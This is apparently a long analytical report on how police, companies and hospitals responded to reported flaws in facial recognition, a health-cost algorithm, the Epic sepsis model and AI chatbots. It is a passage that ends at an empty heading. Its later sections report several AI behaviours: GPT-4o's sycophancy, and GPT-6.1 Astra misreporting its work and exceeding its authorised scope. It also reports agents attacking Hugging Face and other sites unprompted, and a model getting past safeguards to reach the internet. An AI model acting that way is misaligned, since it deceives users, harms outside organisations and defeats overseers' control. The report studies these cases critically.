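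Figures from London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) give a rough idea of how often a search finds the right person. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports the figures, which former Met detective Mike Neville obtained through a freedom of information request. In the year to March 2025, the force received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects, and software identified the person in 2,126 of them, or 12%. If 12% of searches found the right person, about 120 of the 560 results would have been right. Even if the higher threshold had removed all of those, about 300 of the 420 lost results would have been false. But the Met may not have run every image through the software, and its success rate may not be typical of other forces.

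The police do not seem to have collected the data that would show whether the lost matches were useful. HMICFRS found that forces often lacked the information to evaluate what face searches contributed to investigations. The complaints are weak evidence that the matches were useful, because officers see even a wrong candidate as a lead at first and an empty list as a failed search. The NPCC could have tested this by searching with images from solved cases at both settings and counting how often each found the culprit.

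It could also have considered a compromise, such as a threshold that depends on the crime, since missing a murderer is worse than missing a shoplifter. Suffolk Police have a policy of this kind for live facial recognition, which scans passers-by. PoliticsHome's *Home Office keep no record police use live facial recognition* reports that the force normally sets its threshold at 0.55 or above, but may lower it in exceptional circumstances, such as the search for suspects just after a terrorist attack.

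### Effectiveness and human review

Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, the NPCC's lead on the database, defended the reversal in comments quoted by DESIblitz. She said police had made the decision to best protect the public from people who could cause harm, and that existing safeguards protected people from the bias. A trained operator compares every candidate with the probe image by eye, an investigating officer checks the match again, and police are supposed to find corroborating evidence before acting on a match.

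If operators reliably catch wrong candidates, the police have a good argument for a low threshold. A wrong candidate dismissed in a minute does little harm, so the police can accept many of them to find one more rapist or burglar. But the NPL tested only the software and did not measure how many wrong candidates operators catch. The ones they see are also the hardest to dismiss, because the software picked them from millions of photographs for their resemblance to the probe image.

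Review may also reduce the number of errors without spreading them more evenly across groups. Suppose operators dismiss 95% of wrong candidates in every group. At a threshold of 0.80, false matches per 1,000 searches would fall from 99 to about five for Black women, and from one to 0.05 for white women. Far fewer people would come under suspicion, but the ratio between the two groups would stay the same.

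After lowering the threshold again, the police reissued training and guidance to the database's users. The Home Office says the checks had always been in place. The lasting response to the bias was therefore mostly a reminder to the people who decide individual cases, and the experiments on general warnings give little reason to expect a reminder to change their decisions much.

HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* (November 2026) reports that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* adds that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action as a result. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could not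 recall any facial recognition training in the past year, and roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as legal evidence of identification. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the true figures could be better or worse.

Forces must audit 1% of their retrospective search records, which should show whether the checks work. Of the 43 forces in England and Wales, two audited the correct number and ten audited more. The other 31 had no auditor, had an auditor who could not open the database, or sent in an incomplete return or none at all.

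The clearest known failure of review is the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old from Southampton. Thames Valley Police's software matched him to CCTV footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he said he had never visited. The software had confused him with another person of South Asian heritage. It is unclear from accounts of his case whether the match came from the national database. In November 2025, NPCC documents recorded that no force had reported a wrongful arrest resulting from a database search, and HMICFRS later could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any. Given the state of the audits, the lack of reports is weak evidence that no such arrests occurred.

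Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, argues that police should not keep using the algorithm with so few safeguards and at settings more likely to misidentify women, Asian people and Black people.

This objection would apply even if the cost rule favoured the lower threshold, because the rule adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be wrongly returned as the best match at a threshold of 0.70 if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women would be 9% of these people, compared with 1% of arrests in the laboratory's figures. Asian men would be 27%, compared with 7% of arrests, and white men 29%, compared with 69%. The real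 proportions will differ, because the test collection contained equal numbers from each group.

### The replacement algorithm and the inquiries

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. In December 2025 it announced that independent testing had found settings at which the algorithm shows no significant variation between groups, and it expected to introduce the algorithm in 2026. By November 2026 the introduction had been delayed to 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

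The police will still have to choose a threshold with the new software. The NPL found no statistically significant differences in false-match rates between demographic groups when the existing software was set to 0.85. The police moved to a less biased setting in 2024, then abandoned it because it returned too few results. The replacement will help only if it still finds enough suspects at settings where its false-match rates are similar across groups.

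The ICO's inquiries continue. In March 2026, its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* described the regulator's contact with the Home Office about the bias as an ongoing dialogue and called on all forces to test routinely for discriminatory outcomes. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* explains that by August the regulator had audited five forces and found that significant improvements were still needed. It planned a final audit, of the Met, for later in the year. HMICFRS has finished its inspection and made 16 recommendations. The government plans a new law and an independent body with the power to pause deployments.

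### Why Essex Police stopped

Essex Police, by contrast, paused its use of live facial recognition after a study found racial bias. The system uses cameras on police vans to compare passers-by with a watchlist, and the force had commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to test it. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that 188 actors walked past the cameras in Chelmsford. The system identified about half of those on the watchlist, and was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than participants from other groups.

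This differs from the bias in the national database, where the main concern is false matches. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, said that an offender who walks past the cameras is more likely to be caught if they are Black. False matches were rare, but four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, compared with one in four participants. If everyone had been equally likely to be misidentified, a result at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Six errors are too few for a firm conclusion either way.

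The pause had begun months before the public learned of it from an ICO audit in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* found that the force's list of deployments ended on 26 August 2025. Essex Police said they had commissioned two studies, only one of which indicated a potential bias. They stopped using the cameras while they worked with the software provider to review the results and seek an update, and then asked for a further academic assessment. In March 2026 they announced that they had revised their policies and procedures and were ready to start using the cameras again.

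The source of the finding explains only part of the contrast. Essex Police asked for the research and had a legal duty to consider its implications for equality. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), the Home Office commissioned the national test as the system's provider, so that forces could check whether they were meeting that duty. But the NPCC had helped to commission the test and acted on it at first, so it is unlikely to have seen the finding as another body's responsibility.

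The two cases differed more in what police lost by acting. Essex had deployed its cameras 77 times, and its pause did not affect other forces. The higher threshold on the national database affected every force, and investigators noticed the loss at once. It benefited people with custody photographs on file, most of whom would never have known that the software had returned them as a candidate. They had no way to complain when the threshold was lowered again.

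Earlier decisions about live facial recognition also suggest that it matters how much police would lose by fixing a flaw. In 2023 the NPL found that NEC's software treated groups alike at a threshold of 0.6, but produced more false matches for Black people at 0.58 and 0.56. The Met uses the 0.6 setting. In 2024–25, 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts were correct, and they led to 962 arrests. The Met could therefore keep the fairer setting without giving up a tactic it valued.

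Decision-making was also more concentrated in Essex, where one force ran the vans and could stop them. For the national database, the Home Office chose the software and the NPCC ordered the threshold changes, but the NPCC is made up of the leaders of the forces that complained. The ICO might have argued for keeping the higher setting, but it did not know there was a choice to make.

Essex Police also decided for themselves when the problem was solved. The NPL's test of their software, published in March 2026, found true-match rates of 94% for Black men and 86% for white men. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the same direction as the Cambridge result. In its statement about resuming facial recognition, the force gave no new identification rates by group, so the public could not tell whether the difference had narrowed.

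## Telling the developer instead of the user

Essex Police took the Cambridge finding to the company that makes their camera software and asked for an update. Only a developer can change the model, and one repair can reach every customer. A developer may need persuading only once, whereas the warnings in the experiments had to change many people's decisions in case after case.

Outside researchers have told developers about errors in software that classifies faces, an algorithm that selects patients for extra care, and an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A better model followed each time, but it is much less clear how many decisions changed as a result.

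### Naming companies in public

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study Gender Shades tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies a photographed face as male or female. In some standard collections of test photographs at the time, only 5% of the faces were darker-skinned, so software could do well on them while failing badly on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from photographs of members of parliament.

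Buolamwini and Gebru disclosed the results of their *Gender Shades* audit in two steps, much as security researchers report a software flaw. In December 2017 they sent the three audited companies a version of the paper that named none of them, and in February 2018 they published it with the names. Buolamwini and Raji repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos.

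| Company | Error rate, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | no test | 22.5% | no test | 6.6% |
| Amazon | no test | 31.4% | no test | 8.7% |

IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after the private notice, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about 190 days. Accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women and least for lighter-skinned men, for whom the software already made almost no errors. The researchers had not shared their photographs with the companies, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from training on the test photographs.

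The results show that the companies could fix much of the flaw within months. The audit probably prompted the fixes, because IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos adds less, because nobody had tested their software on these photographs in 2017, so it may have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. Buolamwini and Raji also picked Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit, and Amazon because police used its software, rather than choosing companies at random. Still, both companies' error rates in 2018 resembled those of the named companies a year earlier, which is some evidence against the idea that the whole industry was improving anyway.

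The study also can't separate the effect of publicity from that of private notice, since every named company was notified privately and then named publicly. IBM released its update two weeks after the New York Times reported the results, so its engineers had probably started work before the story appeared. But they may have worked faster because they knew publication was coming. Megvii seemed the least responsive in public, at least in English-language sources, yet its error rate for darker-skinned women fell the most, so a company's statements are a poor guide to whether it has fixed its model.

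When IBM tested its update, it measured an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, far below the 17.0% in the table. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, while Buolamwini and Raji counted them all. A customer who accepted every answer should expect an error rate closer to 17%, while one who discarded the less confident answers might get close to IBM's figure but would have no answer for some faces.

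The repairs also covered only gender classification. A later US government test of 189 algorithms examined face matching, the task that matters most to police. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A company that has improved its gender classification may still have matching software that makes more errors for some groups than others.

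In June 2020, following protests over racial injustice, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress regulated it. These decisions came more than two years after the audit. The audit may have contributed, since Amazon shareholders had cited it in a letter asking the company to stop selling to police, but the error rates alone had not been enough to prompt the decisions.

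*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) credits the audit with leading to fairer AI systems, and describes how another company, Twitter, acted on a finding. Twitter used a model to choose which part of a photograph to show in previews. After outside researchers and Twitter's own staff confirmed that the model favoured white faces, the company stopped using it for most previews and showed the whole picture. Users did not have to change anything, because the model no longer made the decision.

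Such cases don't show that developers usually respond this well. *Can AI be Auditable?* points out that most audits are internal and that the public does not always learn of them. People are also more likely to write about an audit that led to a change than about one that a company ignored.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helps hospitals choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care as a substitute, since sicker people usually cost more. Black patients had poorer access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally sick white patients, and the algorithm gave them lower scores.

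Suppose two patients have the same three chronic diseases. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and costs $8,000. If the hospital offers extra care to everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, only the first patient gets it. This would happen even if the algorithm predicted both costs perfectly, so an error rate for its cost predictions would not reveal the problem.

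Telling doctors about the bias would probably have helped less than telling the developer. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect too little past treatment. But even a doctor who knew this would have had to look for patients the algorithm had not selected, while the developer could change what the algorithm predicted.

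Obermeyer and colleagues sent their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. The researchers and the manufacturer then worked together on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. To measure the bias, they counted how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score. The new version reduced this excess by 84%.

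A correction on that scale should change many decisions. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* (2022) cites the researchers' estimate that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the number of places stayed the same, at least 28.8% of them would go to different patients.

But the joint test used past data. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped that the manufacturer would include the improvement in a later version, and did not report that any hospital had started using it. Later accounts make this easy to miss. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* credits the researchers with a corrected algorithm that made much fairer and more accurate predictions, while *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* (2025) still says the biased algorithm guides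 care for over 70 million Americans. Neither is good evidence of which version hospitals use now.

### The Epic sepsis alarm

Epic Systems supplies medical-record software to more than half of US hospitals, and in 2018 it released a model that predicts sepsis. The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, and a score at or above the hospital's threshold can trigger an alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

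*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 of them (18%). It caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

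About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold rule justifies checking every flagged patient if missing a case is at least seven times as bad as an unnecessary check. Sepsis kills and a check may take only minutes, so a nurse could reasonably respond to every alert. But the rule applies to each alert separately, and repeated false alarms may well make staff slower to respond to later alerts.

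Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It called the study's configuration hypothetical and said the threshold suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic said each health system had to balance missed cases against false alarms for its own staff. The researchers had presented the 183 patients as only 7% of sepsis cases, but Epic counted them in the model's favour because clinicians might otherwise have missed them.

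Epic's point that the best threshold depends on who receives the alerts is correct but does not answer the main criticism. According to Fierce Healthcare, Michigan had adopted a threshold within the range Epic suggested. That threshold missed 67% of cases and flagged 18% of hospitalisations. A higher one would have missed more cases, and a lower one would have flagged more hospitalisations.

The researchers also reported the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, and the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

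Much of this gap came from different definitions of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic had in essence trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He did not think Epic's analysis was mistaken, but he thought its definition was the wrong one for hospitals and patients. As with the cost algorithm, users could not correct this by changing a threshold.

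### A better model in some hospitals

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes it as a new type of model, trained locally and based on Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. In a major change, Epic recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use, according to company documents cited in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

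Epic said it adopted the new definition because Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But Sepsis-3 appeared in 2016, two years before Epic released that model, so that does not explain why Epic waited until 2022. The criticism probably influenced the change, although the evidence is mostly the timing.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems. The new version did better at every site and every threshold. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

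The new version still needed very different settings in different places.

| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many cases that a threshold of 14 would catch. The last row covers patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded these patients because the model's scores are unreliable for them. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan therefore catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

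At these thresholds, staff would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that develops within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can reduce this burden by muting repeat alerts for a period after the first, but muting does not make the alerts more accurate and may remove much of their value. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) tested version 2 without local training and found an AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance, once the analysis accounted for muting. A locally trained version might do better.

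Many hospitals did not switch to the new version. Epic told Wong and colleagues that by August 2025, almost three years after its release, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Two county emergency departments ran the original with a threshold of 6 throughout 2023. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) that it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases there, that 7.6% of its alerts were correct, and that the median alert gave no advance warning.

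Keeping the original version may be reasonable. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A small hospital with few such patients could sensibly doubt that Michigan's results applied to it. It would have to test the model on its own patients to find out, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis models without doing so. The work of training the new version locally may also have put some hospitals off.

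Other hospitals dealt with the alerts instead of the model. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that the original model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. A more accurate model changes nothing if doctors still ignore every alert, and the 2026 comparison did not test whether they had started paying attention again. The four health systems kept their procedures the same and changed only which version of the model triggered the alerts, and the researchers did not set out to measure whether fewer patients died.

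Michigan had paused its alerts in April 2020, over a year before its researchers published their results. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* explains that nurses had complained of too many alerts in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. They could notice this without knowing the model's error rate, but missed cases are harder to notice because they produce no alert. The pause may not have been a response to errors, since accurate alerts can also overwhelm a hospital full of very sick patients.

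Michigan later resumed using the original model, which triggered alerts until the new version replaced it in November 2024. By then, more than three years had passed since the university's own researchers showed how many cases the old one missed. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions without sending alerts, but the hospitals depended on them for patient care.

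## Release decisions at AI companies after a flaw was reported

Hospitals were already using the sepsis alarm when researchers reported its flaws. Sometimes a developer's own testers report a flaw before release, when the developer can still withhold the model and users don't have to change anything.

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, although some of its testers had doubts, and began withdrawing it within days. In September 2026, it shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests went badly. OpenAI employees also warned executives about security, and Anthropic delayed work on new models after incidents in its own tests. Some of the evidence on these later cases comes from reporters' unnamed sources.

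### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the 2025 launch. Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health.

The flaw came from training. OpenAI refines its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal probably rewarded agreement. The new signal and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had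 been holding sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, OpenAI had three main sources of evidence about the update's behaviour.

| Evidence | Result | Could it reveal sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of test questions | Generally good | Poorly, as no launch test measured it |
| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | Poorly, as users may like flattery |
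| Expert testers, who talk to the model at length | Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off | Yes, but none of them named it |

OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly concerned harm by malicious users. It had tests for hallucination and deception, which it used more to track progress than to block a release.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. None of this work had become part of the launch process, so nobody had checked whether the update was sycophantic. Some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, which may have been the same problem described differently.

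OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update on the testers' impressions alone. It chose to launch and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, users' feedback and internal monitoring had made it clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

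### What the testers' doubts were worth

OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". The bad outcome alone doesn't prove that, but OpenAI should have given the A/B test less weight. Users would probably enjoy a short trial of either a better model or a more flattering one. The test also counted thumbs-up ratings, which the update's training had rewarded, so good ratings were to be expected.

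In an invented example, one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. Their unease raises the probability of a problem from 10% to 25%. If good and bad updates are equally likely to get a good A/B result, the probability stays at 25% after such a result. A manager who thinks good updates are four times as likely to get one will lower the estimate to about 8%.

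Under the threshold rule from the first section, a company should withhold any update with more than a 10% chance of a problem if it considers launching a bad update nine times as harmful as delaying a good one. The manager would launch this update even though the testers' doubts justified withholding it.

Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation with real numbers, because the company has not said how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. If they object to most updates because they notice any change in tone, their unease is weak evidence of a flaw. OpenAI also wrote its account a week after the failure, when it was easy to see which doubts had been right.

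A developer can reverse a chatbot update quickly, which is a reason to tolerate some risk, but restoring the old version doesn't help people who have already acted on bad advice. OpenAI says it had not fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so it probably underestimated the harm that a sycophantic model could do. Withholding the update would have done fairly little harm by comparison, because users already had a working version.

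OpenAI describes a choice between launching the update and withholding it, but it could also have delayed the update long enough to find out what felt wrong to the testers. If someone had responded to their unease by writing even a short test for excessive agreement, the company might have had a measurement to compare with the A/B result.

It promised several changes to its process:

- to treat behaviour problems, such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good;
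- to add tests for sycophancy to the launch process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- to give more weight to hands-on testing in the final decision;
- to let volunteers try some updates before launch and comment on them;
- to test more thoroughly whether models follow its Model Spec, a document on how they should behave, which already discouraged sycophancy;
- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

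OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence is the most important one, because it changes how the company decides whether to release a model. Most of the other promises would give it more information, but in April 2025 it already had a warning and didn't act on it. OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, or how strongly, before it stops a launch. If it launches another model despite mild unease among testers, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether it has broken the promise.

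### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, after the Wall Street Journal reported the decision earlier that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, where it would have handled more complex tasks with less human help.

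GPT-6.1 Astra behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back for instructions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it sometimes tried to use external tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

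The same model was better at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to stop before finishing a task. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and having it persist through obstacles. A model is not very useful if it stops at every obstacle, but if it always persists, it will sometimes ignore a limit the user meant to set.

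Jain's published remarks do not include test scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or how much usefulness OpenAI gave up. The company also kept part of its investment. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

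| | GPT-4o update, 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Behaviour felt slightly off | More deception, and work beyond authorised scope |
| Form | Testers' impressions | Results of internal tests |
| Recipient | OpenAI staff deciding on the launch | OpenAI's safety team and those deciding on the launch |
| Considerations on the other side | Good test results and users' approval | Better completion of tasks and a planned October launch |
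| Decision | Launch, then withdraw within days | Do not release |

### Why OpenAI decided differently

One explanation is that OpenAI had stronger evidence in 2026. Its tests measured the problem directly and compared the new model with its predecessor, so nobody had to rely on an impression to argue against good scores. The 2025 case offers some support for this. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update when it had only vague doubts, then withdrew it three days later, under the same launch rules, when it had evidence from many users. However, those users were unhappy with the model, so the pressure to act had also grown.

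OpenAI may also have changed its rules. In 2025 it promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, as grounds for blocking a launch. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it was rewriting its preparedness framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks and mostly dated from 2023. Jain said the model had missed a "bar" but didn't say which rule set it. The shelving is consistent with the 2025 promise. It doesn't test the most demanding part of that promise, which was to block a launch on qualitative evidence even when the measurements look good, because the reported measurements of deception and scope were bad.

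The third explanation is that incidents that summer had put OpenAI under pressure. During a test, its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being told to. An unnamed source told Axios that the attack started a broader shift in thinking at AI companies (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). By late September, OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had targeted American government websites and broken into an Australian health system. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI would have found it hard to defend releasing a model that it knew was likely to exceed its authority.

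It is difficult to tell whether a company is responding to this kind of pressure or to what it has learned. The incidents showed that a model acting outside its scope can do real damage to other organisations. A company that had considered this a minor fault would have good reason to raise its estimate of the harm and withhold a model it would previously have released.

OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, in early September, when the Hugging Face attack was already public. It had slowed that launch in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its framework. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within a month of the launch, so the specific findings about that model probably mattered. But OpenAI had disclosed further incidents in the meantime, and days before shelving the model it paused training of its most advanced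 models after one of them got past new safeguards and reached the internet.

OpenAI also had less to lose by withholding the second model, because customers had just received GPT-6 Astra and the company could reuse the base model of Astra's successor. It might have been less willing to shelve a model if it had released nothing for a year and a competitor had been ahead.

Two cases cannot show which difference decided the outcome, because the evidence, the rules, the outside pressure and the downsides of waiting all changed between 2025 and 2026. A better test would be a launch under the new rules in which the measurements looked good but experienced testers were uneasy. The public knows about the GPT-4o launch because it went wrong, so it would also help to know how many models OpenAI released between the two cases after somebody reported a flaw.

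Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also didn't necessarily end its use. ITPro notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, and that the summer's incidents had mostly happened during the company's own evaluations, not through customers. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well, but had an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. Shelving a model may therefore protect customers without much reducing the risk to other organisations.

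### Security warnings at OpenAI

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a September 2026 New York Times report, describes emails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives months before the Hugging Face attack. The employees were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during internal tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols in response.

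The warning was about how OpenAI tested its models, not an error in any particular model. The executives could have added monitoring, slowed the tests or done both without cancelling a release. It is slightly misleading to say they ignored the warning, since they answered the emails and gave a reason. They seem to have understood it and decided that the schedule mattered more.

The warning and the reply are better supported than the claim that no new protocols followed. The New York Times saw the messages, but that claim comes from the two employees, whom the newspaper did not name. They also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months and that the company had dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly.

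Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the company was committed to safety, took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some development. In his published reply, he did not dispute the exchange of emails. The New York Times disclosed in its report that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

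It is uncertain whether more monitoring would have prevented the attack. A later review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone unnoticed at the time, so closer monitoring would probably have revealed some problems sooner. But the safeguards OpenAI introduced after the attack also failed to contain its latest model. The executives' decision looks poor mainly because they reportedly weighed the days or weeks by which extra monitoring might delay a launch, but gave no sign of having estimated the harm that unmonitored tests could do.

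OpenAI eventually responded better to two reports of ordinary software flaws from outside security researchers. In July, the company Hacktron showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, at first called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, but he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' chats. Its report made no progress in the official programme until one of its researchers contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, after which OpenAI fixed the flaw.

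These reports were easier to act on than the employees' emails. Each identified a specific fault that engineers could reproduce and fix, and neither fix required OpenAI to delay a model's release. An employee who says monitoring is inadequate is asking for a slower process, and it may be impossible to show in advance what the extra time would prevent.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on five unnamed sources, describes a longer history of warnings. The sources said that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. These employees feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain details of the company's technology. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

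Will DePue, a former researcher, made a similar point under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. It also said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted systems.

The Reuters story is mostly about theft, so it doesn't confirm the claims about testing, and the two reports may share sources. It also reports that, according to one of the five people, an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face attack. If this is right, OpenAI had heard internal warnings for years and made a large change soon after a public failure. The story doesn't give the executive's reasons, though, and the company may have made smaller changes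 earlier.

### Anthropic's delays

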